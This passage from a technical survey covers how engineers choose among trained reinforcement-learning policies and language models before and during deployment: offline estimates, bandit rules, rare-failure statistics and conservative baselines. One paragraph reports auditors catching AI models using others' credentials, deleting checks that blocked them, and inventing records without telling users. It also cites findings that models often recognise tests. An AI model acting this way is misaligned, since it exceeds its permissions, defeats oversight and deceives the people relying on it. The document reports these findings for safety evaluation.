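The *Bellman error* measures how far a candidate's value estimates are from satisfying the Q-learning equation, in which Q(s, a) equals the average of r plus the highest Q(s′, a′). Engineers pick the candidate with the smallest error. Liu and colleagues prefer a version whose settings can be chosen using held-out data, but they admit that engineers often cannot check whether any candidate's estimates are nearly optimal. If none are, the method can fail badly. Suppose one candidate's estimates are 100 times the correct values. Its policy is optimal, because multiplying every value by 100 doesn't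 change which action is best, but its Bellman error is huge. Engineers would instead pick a candidate with slightly noisy estimates, because its error would be smaller.

In two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, fitted Q evaluation selected a policy nearly as good as the best candidate when the recorded data had about 1,000 episodes and covered every candidate well. Its failures often came from greatly overestimating a single candidate. Shortlisting ten candidates with fitted Q evaluation and then choosing among them by Bellman error worked consistently well, and better than either method alone.

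Results on Atari games were much worse. Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies with conservative Q-learning, varying the penalty weight and the length of training, and scored each with fitted Q evaluation on five datasets. They compared the scores with the policies' true performance using the Kendall rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation was 0.12 in Seaquest and 0.02 in Breakout. Assuming no ties, the scores put about 56 and 51 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In a separate test on the same two games, neither fitted Q evaluation nor the Bellman error consistently beat picking a candidate at random.

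Two games are a small sample, and the data were not collected to cover these particular policies, but engineers' existing logs usually weren't collected to cover their candidate policies either. Published results also make the problem hard to see. Liu and colleagues point out that most papers on offline learning, including the one that introduced conservative Q-learning, report results from algorithms whose settings were tuned by running the resulting policies in the environment. The reported scores therefore depend on a selection step that a hospital or a car maker couldn't safely carry out. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) also judge the estimates too imprecise to decide which policy to deploy, and in *Active Offline Policy Selection* they combine them with a limited number of live trials.

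### The best-looking candidate is usually overrated

Picking the highest of several estimates favours overrated candidates, just as it favours overrated actions. Suppose 20 candidates are all worth 100 points, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 10. The highest estimate is on average about 1.9 standard errors too high, so the winner appears to be worth about 119. The average excess is 1.2 standard errors with 5 candidates and 2.5 with 100. Training more candidates raises the chance that a good one is among them, but it also makes the winner's score less reliable.

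The calculation assumes independent errors. Estimates that come from the same record tend to be wrong in the same direction, which reduces the excess. The calculation also assumes that every candidate is equally uncertain. In practice, uncertainty is largest for the candidates that stray furthest from the record, so ranking by estimated return favours them. Suppose 19 of the 20 candidates have a standard error of 1 and one has a standard error of 10, and all still have a true value of 100. The uncertain candidate will have the highest estimate about 43 percent of the time, whereas random choice would pick it 5 percent of the time.

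Ranking candidates by their lower limits counteracts selection bias, but the more limits engineers compute, the more likely it is that at least one is too high. With 20 independent limits, each with a 5 percent chance of being too high, that chance is 64 percent. Engineers can keep it at or below 5 percent by allowing each limit only a 0.25 percent chance of error. Or they can choose the winner on one part of the record and score it again on a part they have not used. The second score is free of selection bias, but splitting the record in half makes its margin of error about 1.4 times as wide.

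A lower limit is the right way to decide whether a candidate is acceptable, but it may not identify the best one. Yang and colleagues found that ranking by lower limits did not always lead to lower regret. If one candidate's estimate is 100 ± 1 and another's is 110 ± 10, the 95 percent lower limits are about 98 and 94, so the first ranks higher, although the second is probably better. If the scores measure safety, engineers may well prefer the first. If both candidates have already passed the safety checks, choosing the first loses about 10 points on average.

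### Simulators and limited trials

A simulator lets engineers run the candidate itself as often as they like. Ten thousand runs without a failure are strong evidence that the candidate is safe in the simulator, but if the simulated road has more grip than the real one, the resulting confidence level doesn't apply to the real car.

For chatbots, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use real conversations from an earlier model's deployment, with identifying details removed. They keep the beginning of each conversation, have the candidate model write the next reply, and check it for undesired behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted trends in errors correctly 92 percent of the time. For programming tasks, a second language model imitates the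 results of the candidate's tool calls, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. But the recorded situations arose from the earlier model's behaviour. If the new model tends to steer long conversations elsewhere, replaying one reply at a time will not show where they end up.

A limited trial in the real environment can catch problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access. Its staff built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and restored limited access. The trial worked as a check because it was small and someone was watching, but it was also a deployment, so any harm it caused was real.

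### Harm too rare to appear in a test

A candidate that fails 1 percent of the time has a 4.9 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. So if engineers run 300 trials and see no failure, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

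| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 99.7 percent chance of not appearing in 300 trials, but it would cause about 10 failures in a million uses. Engineers who test one candidate need about 300 clean trials to claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 percent. If they test 20 candidates and want at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly making that claim about any of them, they need about 600 clean trials of each.

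Language models handle billions of queries a day, so no test before release can match the scale of their use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a harmful output. An ordinary test runs the query once and records only whether the output was harmful. A query whose sampled outputs all look harmless can still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

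Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2.67, or 0.2 percent, and the most dangerous in 100,000 will have one of 10^−1.78, or 1.7 percent. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

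Tests of the method used Claude models and machine-written queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When forecasting the misuse risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but 900 clean results alone would have shown only that the rate was probably below 1 in 300. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that counted any answer with a key ingredient, 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

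The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. The method also requires engineers to know which behaviour to look for, and either to run the same query many times or to read the probabilities directly from the model. This makes it hard to apply to a car, which never meets a junction under exactly the same conditions twice.

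*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success on a smaller scale. It used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably predict how dangerous the worst of the rest would be. But there were only a little over twice as many unseen queries as test queries, so this is weaker evidence about a deployment with millions of times more queries.

Engineers can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI gives automated auditors large amounts of computing power to alter tasks, observe the model's response and try again. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen in ordinary use, and auditors who find nothing may have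 looked in the wrong places. Every test also assumes that the candidate will behave the same way in use, but language models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that the 12 models they studied rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a real one 76 to 89 percent of the time.

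## Choosing among candidates by running them

Two candidates can both pass every check even though one is much better, and offline estimates often rank them wrongly. Engineers can learn more by letting the candidates act. Statisticians call the problem of choosing which candidate to run a *multi-armed bandit*, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate is a machine, or *arm*, and each episode it controls is one pull of the lever. A pull reveals only that machine's payout, so engineers who use an episode to test a doubtful candidate cannot use it to run the best one.

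### The rule and the score

Li and colleagues apply the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule to whole policies. Given N trained models and a constant β, their algorithm runs like this:

1. Run each of the N models for one episode.
2. Before every later episode, compute a total for each model: its average score so far + β × √(1/n), where n is the number of episodes it has run.
3. Run the model with the highest total for a whole episode.
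4. Record its score, add 1 to its n, and go back to step 2.

Suppose β is 1. A model that has averaged 0.70 over 25 episodes has a total of 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90. A second model has averaged 0.60 over 4 episodes, so its total is 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and it runs next. If it keeps averaging 0.60, it keeps running until it has run 12 episodes, when its total drops to 0.89, below the first model's 0.90.

In full, the score of an episode is

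score = α₁ × total reward − α₂ × number of steps on which the model's action differs from the human expert's

The weights α₁ and α₂ bring the two parts of the score to a similar scale. A robot's motor commands never match the expert's exactly, so for robots a step counts as a disagreement only if the squared distance between the two commands exceeds 0.09. On the hopping task, the best model had a return of 3,387 and 193 disagreements per episode. With weights of 1/3,500 and 1/1,000, its score is 3,387/3,500 − 193/1,000, or about 0.77.

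Under this rule, the model's action runs even when the expert disagrees, and the penalty affects only which model runs later. (In the paper's other method, which trains a model further, the expert's action replaces the model's.) Every disagreement also counts the same, whether the model chose a slightly longer stride or was about to fall.

Because the penalty counts steps, a model that fails quickly has few disagreements. The failed hopping model, with an average return of 39, had only 22 per episode, most likely because it fell over almost at once, which ended the episode. With the weights above, it scores 0.00, well below the best model. If a cautious engineer made each disagreement count six times as much, the best model would score −0.19 and the failed one −0.12, so the rule would choose the failed model.

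### What a low regret leaves out

Written out, the regret of a selection rule over K episodes is

regret = sum over the K episodes of (S* − score of the model that ran)

where S* is the average score of the best of the N models. For a well-chosen β, the regret grows in proportion to √(NK), leaving aside constants and logarithms. A rough argument shows where this comes from. If the N models share K episodes equally, each runs K/N times, and the error in its average score is about √(N/K). The rule cannot reliably tell apart models whose scores differ by less than that, so it may lose about √(N/K) in each of K episodes, which comes to √(NK). With 5 models, that is about 71 points over 1,000 episodes, or 0.07 per episode, and 707 points over 100,000 episodes, or 0.007 per episode.

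To see what this means for harm, return to the robot on the ledge. Suppose its engineers have five candidates that fall in 0, 0.5, 1, 5 and 30 percent of episodes, and nobody knows which is which. An episode scores 1 if the robot gets across and 0 if it falls. Since the rule always runs the candidate with the highest total, it keeps the five totals roughly level. If each candidate's average score matches its true success rate, then with β = 1 a candidate whose success rate is g below the best one's runs for about

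n = 1/(x + g)² episodes

where x is the number that makes the five add up to the total. For 1,000 episodes, x is 0.053. The table compares this with choosing at random and with the bonus from the standard UCB formula, √(2 ln t / n), which grows slowly with the number of episodes t.

| Chance of a fall | Episodes, β = 1 | Falls | Episodes, standard bonus | Falls | Episodes, random choice | Falls |
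|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 353 | 0 | 268 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 295 | 1.5 | 257 | 1.3 | 200 | 1 |
| 1% | 250 | 2.5 | 246 | 2.5 | 200 | 2 |
| 5% | 94 | 4.7 | 180 | 9 | 200 | 10 |
| 30% | 8 | 2.4 | 50 | 15 | 200 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 11 | about 1,000 | about 28 | 1,000 | 73 |

These numbers are approximate, and luck would change them in any one run. With β = 1 the robot falls about 11 times. The online learner from the earlier example, which had already learned the route, fell 224 times with 10 percent random steps and 25 times with 1 percent. Selection is safer than either in this example, but not safer than the learner with 0.1 percent random steps, which fell 2.5 times. The most dangerous candidate does little damage because the rule drops it after about eight episodes. The 5 percent candidate causes twice as many falls because the rule takes longer to distinguish it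 from the good ones.

If every candidate falls 30 percent of the time, the robot falls about 300 times in 1,000 episodes, more than with either online learner. The regret is still zero, because no candidate is better than the others. The √(NK) bound applies to regret relative to the best candidate, so it holds even when all five are dangerous.

The rule has to try each of the original five candidates once, with a 34 percent chance of at least one fall in those five episodes. If the robot can survive falls, 11 falls in 1,000 episodes may be acceptable for finding the best candidate. If the first fall destroys it, the experiment has that same 34 percent chance of ending before the rule makes its first choice.

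With a constant β, the rule can neglect the best candidate for a long time after one early fall. A candidate that falls in its first episode has an average of 0 and a bonus of 1, for a total of 1. A perfect candidate's total always stays above 1, so if there is one, the candidate that fell never runs again, which is harmless. But suppose the best candidate falls in 0.5 percent of episodes, the others fall in 1 percent, and the best one falls in its first episode. The rule will not try it again until each of the others has run about 10,000 times. The standard bonus brings such candidates back sooner, which is why it guarantees low regret for every set of candidates, but in the ledge example this causes 17 more falls. Li and colleagues set β to 1 in all their experiments and remark that a constant usually works well.

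### Results with five models

Li and colleagues tested the rule on three simulated robots and one simulated set of traffic lights, with five models for each task. The oracle in the last column knew the best model in advance. The scores are averages over the last ten episodes:

| Task | Highest estimated value | Random choice | UCB rule | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
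| Hopping robot (Hopper) | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Traffic lights | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

After about 100 episodes, the rule scored almost as well as the oracle on every task. Its gain depended on how misleading the value estimates were. On the walking task, the model with the highest estimate was a poor choice, and running the candidates tripled the score. On the hopping task, the model with the highest estimate was already the best, so running the candidates gained nothing. On the running task, the highest estimate belonged to the model trained without a penalty for unrecorded actions, and that model disagreed with the expert on 559 steps per episode.

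Averages over the last ten episodes leave out any poor results from earlier trials. The worst hopping model probably added few of these, because the rule would run it only twice. Its average score of 0 gives it a total of 1 after one episode and 0.71 after two, while the best model's total never drops below 0.77. Two bad falls could still be expensive with a real robot.

Even the best walking model disagreed with the expert on about 328 of up to 1,000 steps. Another candidate disagreed on only 302 steps but earned a lower return, so it scored only 0.64. The rule therefore accepted 26 more disagreements for 339 more points of return. A score that adds up reward and harm has the same weakness as a penalised reward in training, because someone has to decide in advance how much reward makes up for a given amount of harm. Li and colleagues say the final result may not be acceptable if all the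 models are poor, and suggest further training in that case.

### Spending fewer episodes on the search

The UCB rule treats candidates as unrelated and has to run each of them at least once. With 200 candidates, this takes 200 episodes before the rule makes its first choice. The usual economical answer dates from 2021, when Konyushkova and colleagues, at DeepMind, proposed active offline policy selection (A-OPS). It works as follows:

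1. Estimate each candidate's return from the recorded data, using fitted Q evaluation, and treat the estimate as one noisy measurement.
2. Measure how similar each pair of candidates is. Give both the same recorded states and average the distance between the actions they choose.
3. Fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every candidate an estimated return and a margin of uncertainty, and that assumes similar candidates have similar returns.
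4. Run the candidate with the highest sum of estimated return and a multiple of its uncertainty.
5. Update the estimates for all candidates and repeat. When the episodes run out, recommend the candidate with the highest estimate.

This is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a statistical model to choose the next experiment when only a few can be run. The first step weights each piece of evidence by its reliability. Suppose the offline estimate for a candidate is 0.6, with a typical error of 0.2, and four real episodes average 0.9, with a typical error of 0.4 each. Averaging four episodes halves their typical error to 0.2, so the two figures get equal weight and the combined estimate is 0.75.

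Running one candidate also updates the estimates for similar ones. The correlation between two candidates' returns is exp(−d/l), where d is the average distance between their actions and l is a scale that the method learns from the data. If d is a tenth of l, the correlation is 0.9. Suppose the uncertainty about both candidates is 0.2, and many runs of the first show that its return is 0.2 below the estimate. The estimate for the second then drops by 0.18, and its uncertainty shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.09, although the second has never run. This could help safety as well as speed, since one bad episode can lower the estimates for a whole family of similar policies. But the estimates can be misleading if two candidates choose nearly the same actions in the recorded states and differ in a state that the record lacks.

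Konyushkova and colleagues tested A-OPS on 16 simulated tasks: nine in which simulated bodies move or handle objects, four with a robot arm, and three Atari games. Each task had up to 256 trained policies, and each experiment drew 50 or 200 of them at random. On the robot-arm tasks, A-OPS cut the regret of the offline estimates by more than half in under 100 episodes. Dividing the episodes evenly among the candidates and ignoring similarity did worse than trusting the offline estimates alone. When the number of candidates grew from 25 to 200, A-OPS did almost as well as before, because most of the added policies resembled ones already in the set. But some estimation methods, including importance sampling, produced offline estimates so poor that A-OPS could do better starting without them.

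On a real robot arm that stacked objects, the offline estimates already ranked the policies very well, and A-OPS improved on those estimates after fewer than 200 runs. Konyushkova and colleagues later wrote that making a nearly perfect choice among 20 policies took as long as evaluating two the usual way.

A-OPS minimises *simple regret*, the gap between the best candidate and the one it finally recommends, which differs from the regret that Li and colleagues use. A method that ran 100 disastrous policies and then recommended the best candidate would have a simple regret of zero. Konyushkova and colleagues say they leave safety to the hardware. They assume a safety controller stops a dangerous policy before the end of the episode, which lowers its return and so discourages A-OPS from choosing it again. This works when a longer episode earns more reward. If the reward were minus 1 for every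 second a job takes, stopping early would raise the return unless engineers added a penalty for it.

### How many trials are worth making

Around the same time, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* gave a formula for the expected score of the best policy found when engineers run B policies picked at random. The result depends only on B and the distribution of the policies' scores. Li and colleagues' five hopping models have average scores of 0.00, 0.64, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.77, so the formula gives an expected best score of 0.56 for one policy, 0.69 for two and 0.75 for five. The same policy can be picked twice, so even five picks may miss the best one. Most of the gain comes from the second pick, which usually avoids the failed model.

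Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that no offline method of picking which policies to run was clearly better than picking at random in simulators for stock trading, building energy and industrial control. The best training algorithm depended on how many policies engineers could run, and behaviour cloning was a strong choice when they could run only a few.

Later experiments with larger budgets found that a modest number of trials can greatly improve the choice of policy. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained 16 candidates on each of 16 datasets for simulated walking and running robots. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best that any candidate could reach with further training, picking the candidate with the highest offline estimate scored 31.0 on average.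 Running all the candidates for an equal time and picking the best scored 78.5, and an oracle that knew the best candidate scored 79.0.

This seems to contradict the A-OPS experiments, where dividing the episodes evenly did worse than the offline estimates. The number of trial episodes explains much of the difference. Bozkurt and colleagues allowed 160,000 steps, enough for ten full episodes per candidate, while the A-OPS experiments often had more candidates than episodes. Giving each candidate ten episodes means running every bad candidate ten times, which is harmless in a simulator but could wreck a real robot. Trials also can't find a policy better than the best candidate in the set. On the dataset recorded from a random hopping policy, the best of the 16 candidates scored only 3.8.

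One of several successors to A-OPS, *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2025), selects among 150 learned simulators instead of finished policies. In each of 20 rounds, the method picks one simulator, trains a policy inside it and runs that policy in the target environment. Regret is measured on a scale where 0 is the best choice and 100 is a policy that earns no reward. Across nine datasets for simulated robots, average regret after 20 rounds was 15.7, compared with 42.2 for fitted Q evaluation and 46.5 for choosing the simulator with the lowest prediction error. On one of the nine, fitted Q evaluation was far better, at 19.4 against 74.3. Yang, Hung and colleagues write that the method "does not by itself guarantee safe execution" of the policies it tries, and they recommend adding a safety layer or a fallback policy.

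Robots with many skills often have more possible tests than can be run, so evaluators must choose among them. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) chooses a policy and a task together. It first runs every policy three times on one task, then picks the most informative pair nine times in ten and a random pair otherwise. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to choose the test conditions, and warns that a small random sample may include mostly conditions where the policy does unusually well or badly. Both aim to estimate performance with fewer runs. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses a bandit to select candidates while training them further, so the bandit's arms change during selection.

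### Staying close to a known baseline

None of these methods limits how badly a trial can go. In practice, engineers usually have a policy already in use whose performance they know, and they want any search for a better one to cost little in the meantime. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that earns money from its website, suspects that other designs would earn more, and cannot afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. Their condition is

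total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t

where μ₀ is the average reward of the existing design and α is the share the company can afford to lose, here 0.1. The condition has to hold from the first round on, which ordinary UCB does not ensure, because it explores most at the beginning.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following in each round:

1. Find the arm that UCB would choose.
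2. Add up the reward so far on pessimistic assumptions, using the lowest plausible average for each arm already tried.
3. Add the lowest plausible reward of the arm from step 1.
4. If the sum is at least (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, play that arm. Otherwise, play the existing design.

Suppose the existing design earns 0.5 per round, 0.05 more than the required 0.45. An untried design might earn nothing, which would leave the company 0.45 short for that round. The company therefore runs the existing design nine times to save up 0.45 before trying a new one. As evidence about the new design accumulates, its lowest plausible average rises, and the company needs to save less before each trial. If that average rises above 0.45, the company can use the design without saving up.

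Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the condition holds in every round. With N alternatives and K rounds, and leaving aside constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

√(NK) + N/(αμ₀)

The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the extra regret caused by the safety constraint. For four alternatives and 10,000 rounds in the website example, the terms are 200 and 80. Halving α doubles the second term. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of roughly that size in the worst case. A simpler method plays the existing design until it has built up enough safety margin for the whole search, then switches to ordinary UCB. Its worst-case regret is the first term multiplied by 1/(αμ₀), or about 4,000. In practice, the safety constraint adds less regret if the existing design is close to the best and most alternatives are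 clearly bad, because the bad ones are quick to discard.

The same method can limit falls. Suppose the existing policy on the ledge falls in 5 percent of episodes, so μ₀ is 0.95, and the engineers set α to 0.02. The average success rate must be at least 0.931, which allows 69 falls in 1,000 episodes where the old policy would have had 50. The engineers can run an unknown candidate after 49 episodes with the old policy, even if the candidate is certain to fall. Because the limit applies to the total, it restricts how often a bad candidate can run but not how bad it can be. The method makes sense only if the engineers can tolerate the old policy's falls.

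Trying out whole policies is also harder when the agent cannot reset. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers an agent that acts in one long run. When a trial ends badly, the agent is still in a bad situation, and switching back to the old policy may not start to make up the loss for some time. According to the paper, it is impossible to ensure that the agent has never earned less than the baseline would have. When every episode starts afresh, a full episode counts as one pull and the problem mostly disappears, which is another reason selection suits tasks that reset.

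### Stricter limits and their price

A budget that lets engineers offset a dangerous episode with earlier safe ones is not acceptable everywhere. *Stage-wise* limits forbid this. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Under this limit, no candidate on the ledge with a fall rate above 6.9 percent could ever run, however many safe episodes came before. The engineers must therefore know something about a candidate before its first trial. The paper assumes that rewards depend linearly on known features of each action, so trying one action gives information about others.

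*SHPRR* (2026) searches for the best arm while keeping the realised shortfall against the baseline, rather than the average shortfall, below a budget B at every pull. With a baseline success rate of 0.95, a fall adds 0.95 to the shortfall and a safe crossing subtracts 0.05. If B is 3, three falls in a row stay within the budget but a fourth would exceed it, and it takes 19 safe crossings to make up for one fall. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) caps the expected loss against the baseline at an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Over ten times as many episodes, a limit like Wu and colleagues' would allow ten times as many extra falls, while this one would allow only slightly more.

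*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures how much such a limit raises regret in systems that learn from which of two items people prefer, as recommender systems and chatbots often do. One algorithm without the limit had the lowest regret, but for about the first 190 rounds its total was below the required share of the baseline's. The version with the limit stayed above the baseline throughout, with 2.69 times the regret. Always using the baseline gave 2.47 times the regret of the limited version. For another algorithm, the limit raised regret by only 39 percent. The unconstrained versions do their harm early, when they have the least data and a real deployment has the least evidence to justify it.

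Another way to make a first trial less risky is to run only part of the new policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy, whose data they have, and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. The user states a tolerable rate of violations. The method then caps how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. If the cap is β, the deployed policy takes each action with a probability proportional to the smaller of

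- the new policy's probability, and
- β × the safe policy's probability.

Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action in 5 percent of cases and the new one takes it in 50 percent. The action breaks a rule 30 percent of the time, and the only alternative never does. The new policy would therefore break the rule in 15 percent of cases. With β = 2, the capped policy gives the risky action a weight of 0.10 and the alternative a weight of 0.50, so it takes the risky action one time in six and breaks the rule in 5 percent of cases. We can estimate how often the risky action breaks the rule from the safe policy's record, but only because the safe policy sometimes took that action. If the safe policy never takes an action, the capped policy never takes it either, whatever the value of β.

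Prinster and colleagues set β by starting from the safe end, raising it step by step, and stopping before the first value at which a deliberately cautious estimate of the risk exceeds the tolerance. Estimating the risk at every value and picking the largest that looks safe would favour values whose risk the data happen to understate, the same bias that makes the best-looking candidate overrated. They prove that their method keeps the expected rate of violations within the tolerance even with limited data, provided the environment doesn't change and the losses satisfy certain conditions. In designing biological molecules, a moderate limit also improved the results, because the method wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made. The guarantee concerns an average rate, so it is better suited to a chatbot that occasionally makes a false claim than to a self-driving car.

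*Replay*, which tests a policy against past records, can also screen candidates before any trial. *InvEvolve* (2026) has a language model write rules for restocking a warehouse, replays each rule on earlier data, and deploys only those that appear at least as good as the current rule. It proves that a rule that passes will do no worse than the current one, as long as the replay estimates are accurate enough. Replay suits stock control because much of the demand would have been the same whatever the warehouse ordered. Replay is much less informative about actions that change how people respond. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025), two methods that learned a model of users from the record and then recommended new items violated the safety limit in all 30 simulated runs, although one of them used conservative Q-learning.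 The paper's method started with a cautious policy, recommended new items only when it had enough safety margin, and never violated the limit.

### Switching in the middle of an episode

The rules above run one candidate for a whole episode, but some newer methods choose based on the current state. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses among five candidates with LinUCB, a version of the UCB rule that accounts for the state. Across 12 new task settings, no candidate was used for an entire run. Switching between policies could help a robot that walks best with one policy on flat ground and another on stairs.

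Switching between policies partway through a run also weakens the case for vetting. Checks on each policy cover the situations it reaches on its own, but after a switch, the new policy may start from a state it would never have reached by itself. Two vetted policies can therefore combine into something unsafe, as the two individually acceptable routes through Q did in the earlier example. With five candidates and 20 points at which control may change, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences to check.

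## What can still go wrong with vetted candidates

Li and colleagues give one reason why selection is safer than online learning, which is that it tries out only well-trained models. That reason is enough only if several other conditions hold. With the conditions written out, the argument has five premises:

1. At least one candidate is acceptable.
2. Every candidate is tolerable enough to run at least once.
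3. The environment and the supervisor stay as they were.
4. The score registers the harm that matters.
5. Each candidate runs whole and unchanged.

If all five hold, the search does only tolerable harm and the rule settles on an acceptable policy.

A search can be safe or find a good policy without doing both. If every candidate is harmless but mediocre, the search hurts nobody but finds nothing worth using. If one candidate is disastrous and the rest are excellent, the rule finds an excellent policy only after trying the disastrous one. Vetting can make it likely that at least one candidate is good and none is intolerable. It protects much less against later changes in the environment, harms that nobody measures, or switching policies in the middle of a run.

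### When no candidate is good enough

A set of candidates may contain no acceptable policy even if all of them did well in testing. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested finished policies for a simulated robot arm under changed task conditions. Five of them succeeded in 91 to 98 percent of attempts under standard conditions, but in only 11.7 to 19.8 percent with an obstacle in the arm's path. The UCB rule would settle on the best of these policies and have low regret, but the robot would still fail about four times out of five.

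Engineers can guard against this by adding the policy already in use as an option. Suppose all five candidates on the ledge fall in 30 percent of episodes, and the old policy is known to fall in 5 percent. The old policy needs no uncertainty bonus because its record is long, so its total stays at 0.95. With β = 1, a candidate that averages 0.70 has a higher total until it has run about 16 times. The five candidates therefore run for about 80 episodes and fall in 24, and the old policy runs for the other 920 and falls in 46. That makes 70 falls in 1,000 episodes, compared with 300 if the rule had only the candidates to choose from and 50 if the engineers had used only the old policy.

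The old policy limits the damage, but engineers need new training data to get a better one, and they have to know which conditions to prepare for. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained one of the five policies further on ten example runs for each of eight other tasks, which included obstacles. The policy's success rate rose from 19.8 to 96.3 percent with obstacles, but only from 8.1 to 20.8 percent under changed camera settings.

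### The worst candidate has to run

A selection rule that learns only from trials has to run a candidate before it can drop it, and the algorithm that Li and colleagues use takes these first runs in the order of its list. In each of their four tasks, the first model they list is the one they trained without a penalty for unrecorded actions, and it has the lowest score of the five:

| Task | First model's score | Best model's score |
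|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Hopping robot | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Walking robot | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Traffic lights | 0.01 | 0.79 |

If the algorithm tried the models in this order, it used the worst one for its first episode in every task. At the simulated junction, that model disagreed with the expert 1,641 times per episode, compared with 262 for the model that disagreed least.

Running the most trusted candidate first has no downside, but it only delays the worst candidate's run. Until a candidate has run, the rule's evidence can't show whether it is excellent or disastrous, and the same is true of an online learner's evidence about an untried action. But engineers have vetted the candidate, so its first run is as safe as their checks can make it.

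Engineers can also try fewer unknown policies. Li and colleagues point out that regret falls if engineers use prior knowledge to pick a small set of suitable candidates. However, that set may not include the best policy.

Another way is to make the first run smaller. Software engineers use a *canary release*, in which a new version handles a small share of the traffic while the old version handles the rest. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) applies this to prediction models whose accuracy decays in use. Each retrained model has to pass two canary stages before it replaces the old model, and if it fails either one, the old model returns. Canary releases suit websites, where a trial can be as small as one visitor, but even a single self-driving car can hit someone. Engineers can first run the car on a closed track at low speed, but they then learn little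 about how it will drive on a busy street.

Engineers could also let a human expert override the model during its first runs, as Li and colleagues do when they train a single model further. The score would measure the model and the expert together, so a dangerous model with an alert supervisor could look better than it is. Engineers could detect this by counting the interventions separately.

### When conditions change after the checks

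Li and colleagues consider only cases where the expert and the environment are static, and say that changes in either may call for more sophisticated methods. A change of expert alone can make a comparison between models misleading. Their best hopping model scores 0.77 with 193 disagreements per episode. If a stricter expert disagreed three times as often, the same model would score 0.39 and look much worse than a model that the original expert had scored at 0.72.

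Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list four reasons the environment can change: outside events such as seasons and ageing hardware, goals that people revise, situations that never came up in training, and the agent's own actions. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders changes its own environment, because each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible later. If one candidate controls the matching in the morning and another in the afternoon, the second candidate's score depends partly on where the first left the drivers.

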